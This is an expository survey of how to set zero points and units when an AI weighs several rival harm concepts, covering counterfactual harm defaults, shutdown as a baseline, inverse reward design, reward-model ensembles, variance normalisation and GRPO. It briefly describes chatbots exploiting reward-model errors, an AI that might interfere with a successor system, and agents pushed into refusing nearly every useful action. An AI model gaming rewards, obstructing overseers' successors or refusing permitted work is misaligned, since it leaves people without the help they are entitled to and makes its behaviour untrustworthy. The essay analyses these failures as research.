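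A moral conclusion can also depend mostly on the choice of default. Beckers and colleagues consider a hospital that could save five dying patients by taking the organs of Billy, a healthy passer-by. Their default is that everyone continues in their current state of health, so taking the organs harms Billy and leaving him alone harms nobody. If the default for the five patients were survival, leaving Billy alone would do five units of harm and killing him would do one.

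Beckers and colleagues also allow the zero point, or default, to be an interval rather than a single level. If guests at a child's birthday are expected to bring a present worth $15 to $20, a cheaper one is a harm, a more expensive one is a benefit, and one in that range is neither. Beckers and colleagues also cite experiments by Rigoli and others in which people chose differently between identical gambles depending on whether payoffs in the surrounding context were low or high. Rigoli's group attributed this to a change in people's utility functions. Beckers and colleagues think a change in the default would explain it just as well, which would mean that people's zero points shift with context.

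### Default actions and harm aversion

The counterfactual definition uses an action as its zero point. Richens and colleagues use no treatment as the default when they score the two treatments, but their definition allows any action to be the default. The six groups of patients in the treatment example give the following scores under each of the three possible defaults.

| Default action | Harm of no treatment | Harm of Treatment 1 | Harm of Treatment 2 |
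|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |

Doing nothing goes from joint least harmful to most harmful when the default changes from no treatment to Treatment 1. Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default. They leave the choice to the person asking about harm, and argue that the wording of the question usually implies one. If guidelines require Treatment 1 and a doctor neglects to give it, the natural comparison is with Treatment 1, and doing nothing has an expected harm of 0.30. If a passer-by with no duty of care does nothing, the natural comparison is with no treatment, and the expected harm is 0. The passer-by has failed to benefit the patient, which may also be wrong but is not the same as harming them.

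Beckers and colleagues find the first row unacceptable. If no treatment is the default, a doctor who turns every patient away harms nobody. An agent that minimised harm would also prefer no treatment to Treatment 2, even though 50 in every hundred patients die without treatment and only 20 die with Treatment 2.

Richens and colleagues reject as a misconception the closely related complaint that their definition makes the default action harmless. They argue that any action does no harm compared with itself, just as a drug has no effect when the control group takes the same drug, and that neither result shows the action or drug is good. They add that Treatment 2, despite its positive harm score, may be morally preferable when Treatment 1 is unavailable.

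That defends the definition, but an agent that acts on the scores still needs some way to choose Treatment 2. Richens and colleagues provide one by having their agent weigh harm against utility rather than minimise harm. The agent's harm aversion, λ, in effect makes each unit of harm count as much as 1 + λ units of lost benefit. Compared with no treatment, Treatment 2 saves 40 patients in a hundred and kills 10 who would have lived, so the agent gives it only if 0.40 exceeds 0.10(1 + λ), which means only if λ is below 3. At λ = 0 the agent maximises ordinary expected utility, and the default has no influence.

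Values of λ well above 3 are plausible. Richens and colleagues tried λ = 10 and λ = 100 on a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, which researchers had fitted to randomised trials, with a dose of zero as the default. They consider a fairly large λ appropriate in medicine, where regulators expect benefits to exceed harms by a wide margin. At λ = 100 the best dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. Near the dose that most improves symptoms, a reduction that lost only 2% of the improvement cut the harm by 90%. A doctor can therefore avoid much of the harm by lowering the dose slightly, but Treatment 2 has no smaller dose. An agent with either value of λ would withhold it, leaving 50 patients in a hundred to die. The objection from Beckers and colleagues therefore applies to a strongly harm-averse agent, though not to every agent whose default is no treatment.

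Beckers and colleagues point out that a dispute over precision medicine concerns the same weight, λ. Dawid and Senn defend the usual practice of treating whenever the average effect is positive, which corresponds to λ = 0. Mueller and Pearl want harm to count for more than benefit, and seem to favour treating only if the probability of benefit exceeds (1 + λ) times the probability of harm. They too measure harm against no treatment.

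One clear advantage of measuring harm against a default action, rather than penalising risk, is that the agent isn't deterred by risks that were already there. Richens and colleagues imagine an AI assistant managing Alice's $80 investment, whose return has a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply her stake by anything up to 20, cancel the investment and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 whatever happens. An agent that penalises variance never makes the trade, however strong the penalty, because Alice would still be exposed to the market. If the penalty is strong enough, it cancels the investment. An agent that measures harm against leaving the investment alone doesn't count market losses that would have happened anyway. With λ above about 12 it makes the trade, and with a lower λ it multiplies the stake by 20.

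### Shutdown as the zero point

An AI that is unsure which of many utility functions is correct could use immediate shutdown as the default for all of them. Its designers add a constant to each candidate function so that immediate shutdown has an expected utility of 0. The AI then looks for the policy whose lowest expected utility under any candidate is highest. Because shutdown has an expected utility of 0 under every candidate, the AI does something else only if it expects no loss under any of them. This design is meant to keep the AI's impact low. If the correct function is in the set, the AI never chooses a policy that it expects to be worse than shutdown by that function.

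This choice of zero partly solves the problem of units. Multiplying a candidate by a hundred doesn't turn a gain into a loss, so the AI can test whether a policy is acceptable without an exchange rate. It still needs one to choose among acceptable policies, because it compares the size of each policy's smallest gain.

The test can be so strict that the AI never acts. Suppose the set contains a function v and its negative, −v. A policy that raises v by 3 lowers −v by 3, so its lowest value is at most −3. The same is true of a policy that lowers v by 3. No policy can therefore improve on shutdown, and the only other policies that might match it are those that leave v unchanged.

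The candidates don't have to be exact opposites for this to happen. If no treatment plays the role of shutdown, Treatment 2 does 0.20 better on the causal concept and 0.10 worse on the counterfactual one, and that loss rules it out at any exchange rate. An agent that starts with many plausible harm concepts will probably find that almost any useful action is worse than shutdown on at least one of them. It will then refuse to act, for much the same reason as the doctor who turns every patient away.

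Setting every candidate function to 0 at shutdown partly answers the objection that, under the worst-case rule, a function with values far below the others would take up all the AI's attention. But one function may still be much harder to raise above 0 than the rest, and the AI will then spend most of its resources on that one. A softer minimum might help, such as one that works more like an average while the AI has few resources and approaches the true minimum as it gains more.

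Another objection is that if one candidate function is simply a mistake, the AI might foresee that people will notice and build a successor without it. The mistaken function would do badly under that successor, so the AI would have a reason to interfere. But the forecast for shutdown already includes people building the successor. If the successor's values are also in the set, the AI would not obstruct the successor, because doing so would push those values below 0. Nothing protects the successor's values if they are missing from the set.

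All this depends on the AI's forecast of what would happen without it, including what people would go on to build. The guarantee also holds only in expectation, given what the AI knows. If its designers know something it doesn't, they may foresee harm from a policy when the AI expects none.

### Reference points for a cautious robot

The robot in *Inverse Reward Design* gets its zero point from the conditions its designer had in mind. It treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted. A candidate reward function is more probable the better it scores the behaviour that the written function produces on the training map. That map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, so candidates that penalise, ignore or reward lava fit the evidence equally well.

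As with the two treatments, the worst-case rule favours whichever option counts as zero. The robot stays on the dirt if it measures from a dirt cell, but it walks into the lava if it measures from a lava cell, because dirt then counts as a loss under the candidate that gives lava a high value.

The paper's appendix compares three reference points. If the starting position counts as zero, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure. If zero is the average of what the robot would have encountered while following its written reward on the training map, the robot tends to look for familiar conditions. The third option subtracts from each candidate reward function a measure of how much reward it gives across all possible routes, so a candidate that gives high reward on every route has no special influence.

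In a preliminary comparison to find the best planner for the main experiment, the training average did best. The suggested explanation is that the test maps were only 5% lava and otherwise resembled the training map, so the robot could usually find a familiar route. The training average might be a poor guide in a completely unfamiliar place, and according to the appendix, the right choice probably varies with the situation.

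In the main experiment, the robot avoided lava even when the map did not label it as lava and the robot had only 50 raw readings for each cell. A second test used two sensors whose readings had always matched in training. On the test map, one sensor identified some cells as the target while the other identified them as grass. A robot that took its reward literally could head for those cells, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified.

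The robot must also decide whether to take the worst case for a whole route or for each step. Suppose a route crosses two cells. One candidate gives them −5 and 5, and another gives them 5 and −5. Over the whole route, each candidate's total is 0, so the worst case is 0. If the robot takes the worst case for each step, it scores each cell −5 and the route −10, although no candidate gives the route that total.

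The step-by-step method is more pessimistic, but it was substantially more reliable in the appendix's comparison, probably because the robot works from a limited sample of candidates. The step-by-step method needs each dangerous kind of terrain to be penalised by at least one candidate in the sample, while the whole-route method needs a single candidate that penalises all of them.

Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, extends this work to a robot that repeatedly asks a person, simulated in the experiments, to choose between reward functions as it meets new environments. Liampas lists three ways to be cautious: take the worst case for each state, take it for each whole trajectory, or first compare each state's reward with that of some baseline features. The experiments test only the first, plus a penalty on the variance of a state's reward across the sampled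 reward functions. In the gridworld, a mild variance penalty did best. When the penalty was strong, or the agent took the worst of 100 samples, it stayed close to its starting position. Liampas calls this "blindness to success" because the agent gives certainty so much weight that it ignores its goal.

Those experiments have a zero point too, although nobody chose it as a default. A state's reward is a weighted sum of its features, minus a fixed penalty for each step. A state whose features are all zero would get the same reward under every candidate reward function, so a cautious agent will tend to favour states whose features are near zero, whatever those states are like.

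### Free constants in learned reward models

Developers of chatbots usually get their scores from a reward model, a neural network that rates responses. They train it on people's choices between two responses to the same prompt, using a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that people prefer response y₂ to response y₁, given a prompt x, is

σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

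The predicted probability is 50% if the two scores are equal, 73% if the gap is 1, and 88% if the gap is 2. Scores of 1 and 2 give the same prediction as scores of 101 and 102, so the training data fit both pairs equally well. The constant added to the scores can even differ from prompt to prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a formal proposition and concludes that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device".

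With one reward model, the free constant doesn't affect the choice between responses to a prompt, because it shifts all their scores equally. It can affect the choice when developers combine several models into an *ensemble*, which they do because a chatbot in training can learn to exploit the errors of a single model. Suppose model A gives two responses scores of 2 and 0, and model B gives them 0.5 and 1.5. The lowest score is 0.5 for the first response and 0 for the second, so a rule that compares lowest scores picks the first. Subtracting 10 from both of model B's scores changes none of its predictions, but the lowest scores become −9.5 and −8.5, and the rule picks the second response. The average favours the first response by 0.5 in both cases.

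Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that this makes the minimum and the median of an ensemble meaningless. A penalty for disagreement between models has the same weakness, since shifting one model's scores changes how far they are from the others'. To fix this, they add a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. In the example, model A's scores become 1 and −1, and model B's become −0.5 and 0.5. The lowest scores for the two responses are now −0.5 and −1, so the minimum rule picks the first response, as averaging does. With two models and two responses centred this way, the minimum rule and averaging always agree, because both favour the response preferred by the model with the larger gap between its scores.

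The remedy is unnecessary for models that learn from labels on single responses, such as whether a summary is factual or a comment is toxic, because those labels determine the level of each score as well as the differences between scores. Anyone building harm scores can therefore get a zero point by asking people "is this harmful?", which asking only "which of these is worse?" would not provide.

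Even when the minimum has a meaning, it may not be the best rule. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five models and found the minimum inferior overall to the mean, the median, and the mean minus the standard deviation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports better results for the minimum, also with five models, using a much larger reward model in place of human judgement. The researchers generated many responses and kept the one whose lowest score was highest. They saw no overoptimisation, which occurs when higher scores from the reward models start to mean worse responses, even after they deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons. With those labels, choosing by the average did lead to overoptimisation.

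The two experiments differ in several ways, including whether they used human or artificial preferences, so they don't isolate the effect of the zero point. But the five models that Coste and colleagues trained shared a pretrained network, data and settings, and differed only in their random seeds, which may have kept their free constants fairly close. Rival definitions of harm have no such common origin, so success with near-identical reward models is weak evidence that an agent can safely take the highest of several unadjusted harm scores.

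Later work treats centring as routine, but different methods put the zero in different places. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires the scores of all the compared items to add up to zero, so zero is the average score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists subtracting a running mean of the rewards among its improvements to reward models. If that mean covers many prompts, subtracting it removes one overall constant but leaves each prompt's own constant in place.

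None of these zeros means "no harm". If every response to a prompt is dangerous, the average one still scores 0, and the least dangerous scores above 0. Centring lets a developer compare how far from typical two models' scores place a response, which may be enough for choosing between responses. It doesn't show whether the chatbot should give any of them. For uses such as blocking unsafe responses, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step that converts scores into probabilities.

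Averaging avoids the problem of the free constant, but it can't correct a mistake that all the models share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble of unbiased models grows, averaging leads to the policy that the true reward would produce. If the models share a bias, averaging leads to the policy that the biased reward would produce. Eisenstein and colleagues had seen this in practice, when all five models in an ensemble rated highly a long-winded reply that didn't answer the question. Similarly, if every harm concept takes refusal as its default, an agent that averages over them will underrate the harm of refusing, however many concepts it uses.

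Even a sum of scores depends on the zero point if the developer first applies a nonlinear function to the scores. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop a high score for helpfulness from making up for a very low score for harmlessness. They set a threshold for harmlessness, multiplied any shortfall below it by a penalty factor, and took a logarithm above it so that further gains counted for less and less. They then added the score for helpfulness. After searching a small set of values, they chose a penalty factor of 2 and a threshold of 0. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the resulting chatbot's answers on harmlessness in 75% of the comparisons that were not ties, and helpfulness stayed about the same.

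The threshold works like the default in the formula for harm, because moving it changes the gaps between options. For example, the transformation turns harmlessness scores of 1 and −1 into 0.69 and −2, a gap of 2.69. If the second response is more helpful by 1.5, the first still wins. Adding 2 to both original harmlessness scores, which pairwise training can't rule out, changes the transformed scores to 1.39 and 0.69. The gap shrinks to 0.69, and the second response wins. Since the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt, a threshold of 0 may be stricter for one prompt than for another.

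## Setting the unit from the spread of each concept's scores

An agent that has fixed a zero point still needs a unit. It can set one by measuring the spread of each concept's scores and rescaling them so that the spread is the same for every concept. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord call this *statistical normalisation* in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. The method uses only the scores, so it works for concepts that have no obvious unit in common. The agent must also decide whether to measure the spread within one decision or across many, which the next section covers.

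### Six measures of spread

Let h(a) be a concept's harm score for option a, and let m be the unweighted average of the concept's scores over all the options. Each method divides all of a concept's scores by a chosen distance, so that this distance becomes 1 for every concept.

| Method | Distance that becomes 1 |
|---|---|
| Range | highest score − lowest score |
| Max-mean | m − lowest score |
| Mean-min | highest score − m |
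| Variance | σ, the square root of the average of (h(a) − m)² |
| Mean absolute difference (MD) | average size of h(a) − h(b) over all pairs of options |
| Mean absolute deviation around the median (MADAM) | average size of h(a) − median score |

The names "max-mean" and "mean-min" come from work on choiceworthiness, where higher numbers are better, so "max" refers to the least harmful option. If a concept gives every option the same score, all six distances are 0. The agent then leaves the scores unchanged, since such a concept can't affect the choice.

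Lockhart proposed range normalisation in 2000 as the "Principle of Equity among Moral Theories". Mean-min and max-mean come from objections to this kind of rule. Sen had already doubted that the matching rule for people's utilities was uniquely fair. One could just as well set each person's worst option to 0 and make that person's utilities add up to 1, which amounts to mean-min when the number of options is fixed. Sepielli asked why we should equalise the distance from best to worst rather than, say, from best to average, as max-mean does. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord added the last three methods.

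The medical example shows the methods at work. With both treatments available, the scores are as follows.

| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual concept | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Causal concept | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The causal score for no treatment is 0.46, up from 0.40, because withholding both drugs also causes the deaths of 6 patients whom only Treatment 1 would have saved. The range is 0.10 on the counterfactual concept and 0.30 on the causal one, so range normalisation makes one unit of counterfactual harm equal three units of causal harm. The other five methods give exchange rates between 2.8 and 3.4.

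Treatment 1 has the lowest expected harm at any of these rates. An agent with equal credences ranks Treatment 2 above no treatment only if the rate is below 2.6. All six methods give a higher rate, so no treatment comes second, whereas at a rate of one to one it comes last. The counterfactual scores lie closer together, so every method scales them up.

### Equal say

Lockhart defended range normalisation by comparing it to an election, in which each vote counts the same however strongly the voter feels. MacAskill and colleagues call the underlying idea *equal say*, meaning that theories held with equal credence should have equal influence on decisions. They justify it by appealing to neutrality, on which a good procedure shouldn't generally recommend actions that are very bad according to a theory someone is very confident in, whichever theory it is.

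Some natural exchange rates violate this badly. Total utilitarianism ranks populations by the sum of their wellbeing, and average utilitarianism ranks them by the average. The philosopher Brian Hedden, whom MacAskill and colleagues quote, considers treating a unit of total wellbeing as equal to a unit of average wellbeing. An agent can raise the population from 6 billion to 24 billion at the cost of halving average wellbeing. The total rises by 6 billion times the old average, while the average falls by half its old value. The agent must therefore go ahead unless it is more than 99.9999999916% confident in average utilitarianism. If the exchange rate is instead set so that the two theories agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism determines almost every real choice.

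Another of their examples is a near-absolutist theory, which permits a lie only for a benefit as great as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.0001% in this theory and is otherwise sure of utilitarianism. The obvious way to compare the two theories is to assume that both give a life the same value and that the near-absolutist theory adds a very strong reason against lying. A lie is then as bad in expectation as losing one-millionth of 10¹⁰⁰ lives, or 10⁹⁴, so the agent shouldn't lie even to save everyone on Earth. Philosophers call this problem *fanaticism*.

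In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) describe a firefighting robot that has time to reach only one of two rooms. The right-hand room contains one collapsed person, and the left-hand room has an even chance of containing four. On a utilitarian theory, the harm is 1 if the robot goes left and 2 if it goes right. On a duty-based theory, it is 10,000 and 1,000. With only 1% credence in the duty-based theory, the expected harm is 100.99 for left and 11.98 for right, so the robot goes right. The duty-based theory determines the choice at any credence above about 0.011%. Normalising by any of the six methods makes the gap between left and right the same size on both theories, so the robot follows the utilitarian theory, which has 99% credence, and goes left.

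Szabo and colleagues agree that fanaticism is unacceptable but reject this solution. They say the large numbers represent the force of an obligation, such as the ban on torture in international law, so one can't simply normalise them away. They would keep the scores and replace averaging with another rule.

### Lopsided theories and theories with two classes

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord first test the methods on theories whose extreme scores all lie on one side. A "Top-Heavy" theory rates most options near the top and a few as terrible, and a "Bottom-Heavy" theory rates most near the bottom and a few as excellent. Suppose a Top-Heavy harm concept gives 0 to one option out of a hundred and 1 to the rest, while a Bottom-Heavy concept gives 1 to one option and 0 to the rest. Since each is the other inverted, giving them equal say suggests that the gap between 0 and 1 should be the same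 size on both. Max-mean divides the Top-Heavy scores by 0.01 and the Bottom-Heavy scores by 0.99, so the gap becomes 100 on the Top-Heavy concept and about 1 on the Bottom-Heavy one. Mean-min does the reverse. The other four methods treat the two concepts alike.

Range normalisation fails on another pair of theories. A "Bipolar" theory sorts options into two classes, such as those that violate rights and those that don't, with little difference within each class. Under an "Outlier" theory, most options are about equally good, but a few are extremely good or extremely bad.

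In their example, Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% credence in a bounded form of utilitarianism. The utilitarian scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to Sophie's door, and a lie would save her family. Range normalisation makes the absolutist gap between lying and not lying as large as the whole utilitarian scale. If a happy life is as good as a life of agony is bad, that gap equals 20 billion happy lives, so Sophie may lie only if it would save more than about 200 million people. Even if her credence in the absolutist theory were 0.000001%, she would need to save 200 people.

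Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that variance, MD and MADAM do better, because they give Bipolar theories a smaller range than Outlier theories. How much better depends on how rare the outliers are. Suppose that a tenth of all options involve lying, and that one option in a million is at an end of the utilitarian scale, with both ends equally common, while the rest differ by only a few lives. Then σ on the utilitarian scale is about 10 million lives, and under variance normalisation Sophie may lie only to save more than about 340,000 people. MD lowers the threshold to about 1,100 and MADAM to about 1,000. Under all three, she would still have to let her family die. If σ were only 100 lives, she could lie to save four people under variance normalisation. Variance normalisation therefore solves Sophie's problem only if extreme options are rarer or less extreme than in the first example,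 because squaring the distances gives those options much of the influence that they have under range normalisation.

### Two arguments for variance normalisation

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that a few cases can't settle the matter, so they also try to derive a method from equal say.

One derivation starts from a concept that gives every option the same score and so has no influence on the choice. The further a concept's scores are from being equal, the more influence it has. The derivation measures this distance by treating the concept's scores as a point in a space with one axis for each option. In a choice between no treatment and Treatment 2 alone, the causal concept is at (0.40, 0.20), and the nearest point with equal scores is (0.30, 0.30), at a distance of 0.141. The counterfactual concept is at (0, 0.10), and the nearest point with equal scores is (0.05, 0.05), at half the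 distance, 0.071. Doubling the counterfactual scores makes the two distances equal, which matches the threshold of k = 2 at which an agent with equal credences is indifferent between the two options.

With n options, the nearest point with equal scores always gives every option the average score m, and its distance from the original scores is σ√n, where σ is their standard deviation. Since n is the same for every concept, equal distances mean equal variances.

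The derivation assumes finitely many options of equal weight and straight-line distance. Adding up the gaps along each axis instead puts the nearest equal scores at the median, which gives MADAM. Using only the largest gap puts them halfway between the extremes, which gives range normalisation. Max-mean and mean-min don't correspond to any distance in this family. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues like straight-line distance because it treats all directions in the space alike, but they admit that this is partly a matter of mathematical taste. A slanting direction is a blend of several options' scores, and it is hard to see why an agent trying to avoid harm should care about symmetry between blends and single options.

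The other derivation uses the idea of *voting power*, the chance that one person's vote decides an election when we know nothing about how others will vote. The equivalent for a theory is the chance that a tiny amount of extra credence in it changes which option ranks highest. The chance that this extra credence reverses the order of any two options is proportional to the gap between them on that theory. Only MD normalisation makes this chance, averaged over all pairs, the same for every theory.

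But a theory's influence arguably also depends on how much better the new choice is by that theory's standard. The chance of a reversal and the gain from it are both proportional to the gap, so their product is proportional to the gap squared. A gap three times as large counts nine times as much. The average squared gap over all pairs is 2σ², so only variance normalisation gives every theory equal influence by this measure. The gains have no units of their own, so the proof measures them in the same normalised units that the agent uses to choose.

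This proof assumes ignorance in two respects. Before the extra credence is added, the agent's other credences must not favour any option, and whether an option is available must not depend on which others are. Neither assumption fits harm concepts well. Rival definitions of harm often count the same acts as harmful, so the agent's other credences will usually favour some options over others. A chatbot can also refuse in almost every decision, while most of its other options are available in related groups.

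Variance is the only method that both derivations support, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think it follows from the most natural version of each. They call their conclusion tentative.

### Armstrong's axioms

Stuart Armstrong worked on the problem with the same three researchers but put the emphasis elsewhere. *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* sets out conditions that a normalisation should meet, including these four:

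- *Utility reflection*: reversing the sign of all a theory's scores reverses its normalised scores and changes nothing else.
- *Cloning indifference*: adding a copy of an option, with the same score as the original on every theory, makes no difference.
- *Weak irrelevance*: if the agent will observe one of two things, and no theory cares which, ruling one out makes no difference.
- *Strong irrelevance*: the same holds when the agent might also observe something else.

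Armstrong checked five methods against these conditions. The table adds the results of the two derivations.

| Method | Equal distance | Equal voting power | Reflection | Cloning | Weak irrelevance | Strong irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | If only the largest gap counts | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Max-mean | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mean-min | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
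| Variance | If distance is straight-line | If gains count | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| MD | No | If only chances count | Yes | No | No | No |
| MADAM | If gaps add up | No | – | – | – | – |

Only range normalisation meets all four of Armstrong's conditions. Variance normalisation fails two of them, cloning and strong irrelevance, so the dispute between the two methods is over those conditions.

The failure on cloning can change a decision. Suppose the doctor in the medical example can give Treatment 2 in the morning or in the evening, with the same results. The counterfactual scores become 0, 0, 0.10 and 0.10, and the causal scores become 0.46, 0.16, 0.20 and 0.20. The exchange rate under variance normalisation falls from 2.8 to 2.4, which is below the threshold of 2.6, so Treatment 2 moves ahead of no treatment merely because there are two times of day to give it. Under range normalisation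 the rate stays at 3. MacAskill and colleagues reply that options should have sizes, so that the morning and evening doses share the weight that Treatment 2 had before. This keeps the rate under variance normalisation at 2.8, but someone has to decide the sizes.

Strong irrelevance is harder to picture, so suppose an AI will receive either a medical question or a legal one, with equal probability, and can answer each in two ways. Under one harm concept, the medical answers differ in harm by 1 and the legal answers are equally harmful. Under another, the reverse is true. Armstrong treats complete policies as the options, where a policy fixes a response to everything the AI might observe. Over these policies, both concepts have the same σ. Now suppose the AI sees the result of a coin toss before each legal question. The coin doesn't affect harm under either concept, but a policy can now give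 the harmful legal answer after heads and the harmless one after tails. Such policies have a middling amount of legal harm, so σ falls for the legal concept, and variance normalisation makes each unit of legal harm count 41% more. Range normalisation doesn't change, because the best and worst policies are as harmful as before.

Armstrong regards this as a serious worry, since the world is full of details that are irrelevant to every theory, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues can avoid this example because they prefer to find the variance within each decision and then average over decisions. Dividing the legal decision into two equally likely halves doesn't change that average. The disagreement over cloning is deeper, because the complaint about Sophie was that range normalisation ignores how many options a theory places in each class, and a method that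 ignores copies can't always take those numbers into account.

A commenter on the post argues that nobody should be able to favour one theory by adding impossible outcomes that are extremely good or bad according to its rival. Armstrong's list also omits this condition, which range normalisation would fail because a single such outcome can set a theory's entire scale.

Armstrong did not settle on range normalisation either. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* expresses a long-standing liking for max-mean, which gives each theory an equal chance to move the outcome from a random policy to the one it ranks highest. The post then replaces the random policy with a "random dictator", who picks a theory at random, weighted by credence, and follows it. Copies of options no longer matter, but each theory's scale now depends on the others. Suppose an agent has 90% credence in one theory and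 10% in another, and the two disagree about two options. The random dictator already follows the more probable theory nine times out of ten, so the gap between the dictator's expected result and the best result is smaller for that theory. Normalisation therefore stretches its scores more, giving it 81 times the weight of the other theory instead of nine times. The post acknowledges this double counting of credence but doesn't find a satisfactory fix.

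### How much a narrow concept should weigh

Harm concepts often resemble Bipolar theories, because many simply sort acts into harmful and harmless. Suppose a concept gives harm 1 to a share q of options and 0 to the rest. The average score is q. A harmful option differs from it by 1 − q and a harmless one by q, so the variance is

q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q² = q(1 − q).

After variance normalisation, the gap between a harmful and a harmless option is 1/√(q(1 − q)). The other methods give different gaps, shown here rounded.

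| Share of options counted as harmful | Range | Variance | MD | MADAM | Max-mean | Mean-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 5.6 | 10 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 1 | 100 |

Variance normalisation therefore makes a harmful act count five times as much under the narrow (1%) concept as under the broad (50%) one. If an agent must choose between two acts, each harmful under only one of these concepts, an agent who averages will avoid the act that is harmful under the narrow concept whenever their credence in that concept exceeds about one in six. An agent who uses the worst-case rule, with zero set at "no harm", will avoid that act at any credence, because its worst score is 10 and the other act's is only 2.

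The case for this extra weight is that a narrow concept seldom has any effect. If the agent picks two options at random, the 1% concept distinguishes between them only 2% of the time, compared with 50% for the broad concept. Multiplying how often each concept distinguishes two options by the square of its gap gives 2 for both, which is the balance needed for the voting argument. The extra weight is also appropriate for concepts that are narrow because they cover only grave acts, such as killings.

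A concept can be narrow for other reasons, though. One definition of deception might count only statements that are literally false, while another also counts misleading omissions. A false statement could be equally bad under both. But if 1% of replies are deceptive under the narrow definition and 50% under the broad one, variance normalisation makes a false statement five times worse under the narrow definition, even though the two differ only on omissions. An agent that came to believe that omissions are also deceptive would have to treat false statements as much less serious than before.

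The formula is also symmetrical, so a concept that condemns 99% of options gets the same gap of 10 as one that condemns 1%. Nobody could defend the first concept's gap by saying that the concept covers only grave acts. If an AI's definition of harm condemned nearly everything except refusal, it would be nearly useless, yet variance normalisation would make it push the AI strongly towards refusing.

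The same formula appears in language model training. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a model writes several answers to a problem, and each answer's reward is adjusted by subtracting the group's average and dividing by σ. If correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0 and a share p are correct, then according to *SPPO* (2026) a correct answer ends up with about √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one with −√(p/(1 − p)). The gap between them is 1/√(p(1 − p)). *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the same expression as the extra weight that GRPO places on very easy and very hard problems. For a group split 7–1, an example from *What Broke & Why* (2026), the formula gives a gap of 3.0, compared with 2 for an even split, although the model can learn most from evenly split problems. A variant, Dr. GRPO, therefore drops the division.

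*MO-GRPO* (2025) finds the opposite problem when training uses several rewards at once: GRPO favours whichever reward has the highest variance, and the model may learn to exploit it at the expense of the others. Rescaling each reward by its variance prevented this in tests on machine translation, instruction following and a simple gambling problem.

The two findings are compatible. A correct answer is worth the same on every problem, so dividing by σ distorts a comparison that was already sound, but translation and readability scores have no shared unit, so they need some rescaling. The definitions of deception above are closer to correct answers, because they agree about what a false statement is and how bad it is. For such pairs, variance normalisation gives the narrow concept unwanted extra weight.

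### Objections to equal say

Sepielli objects that fairness is owed to people such as Kantians, not to theories such as Kantianism, and that if a theory implies that little is at stake, the agent should represent it that way. MacAskill and colleagues accept this as an objection to using equal say to discover how theories compare, but they use equal say only where there is no such comparison to discover. An agent in that position still has to act, and any exchange rate it picks will favour some theories over others, so it needs a rate it can defend as neutral.

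Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that one might rescale even when a true comparison exists. A society that could measure everyone's preferences might still limit the influence of a "utility monster", a person whose preferences are strong enough to outweigh everyone else's. That analogy is about people, so it doesn't fully answer Sepielli. It applies better when credences represent people, as when Szabo and colleagues define a theory's credence as the extent to which a society supports it. Normalising harm concepts would then treat their supporters equally, although a concept's supporters might themselves believe that most harms are minor.

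A related objection is that some theories have lower stakes than others. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a man called Meursault who gradually becomes a nihilist. He stops believing that art has value, then that other people's interests matter, and finally that his own happiness does. He seems to see less and less value in the world. But if he normalises at every stage, each loss makes whatever remains more important, until the last value disappears and everything drops to zero at once. The same would happen to an agent gradually persuaded that most acts on its list of harms were harmless. As the list shrank from half of all options to 1%, the weight of each remaining harm would rise from 2 to 10.

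MacAskill and colleagues consider this a good argument against treating variance normalisation as the true account of how theories compare, and they use it only for theories that can't be compared at all. This restriction matters for the counterfactual and causal concepts because both measure harm in deaths, and an agent might reasonably think that a death counts equally on either. If so, the six methods' rate of about 3 is wrong, and the error reverses the ranking of Treatment 2 and no treatment. Normalisation is easier to justify when the agent has looked for agreed cases and found none.

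The last objection is that the variance may not exist. Total utilitarianism has no best option, because adding happy people can always make a world better, so range normalisation can't be applied to it. MacAskill and colleagues see it as an advantage of variance that it can handle many theories like this, provided that extreme options are rare enough. But it can't handle all of them. Suppose a concept gives two-thirds of options a harm of 2, and each doubling of the harm is a third as common. Then two-ninths of options score 4, two twenty-sevenths score 8, and so on without end. The average harm is 4, but the variance is infinite.

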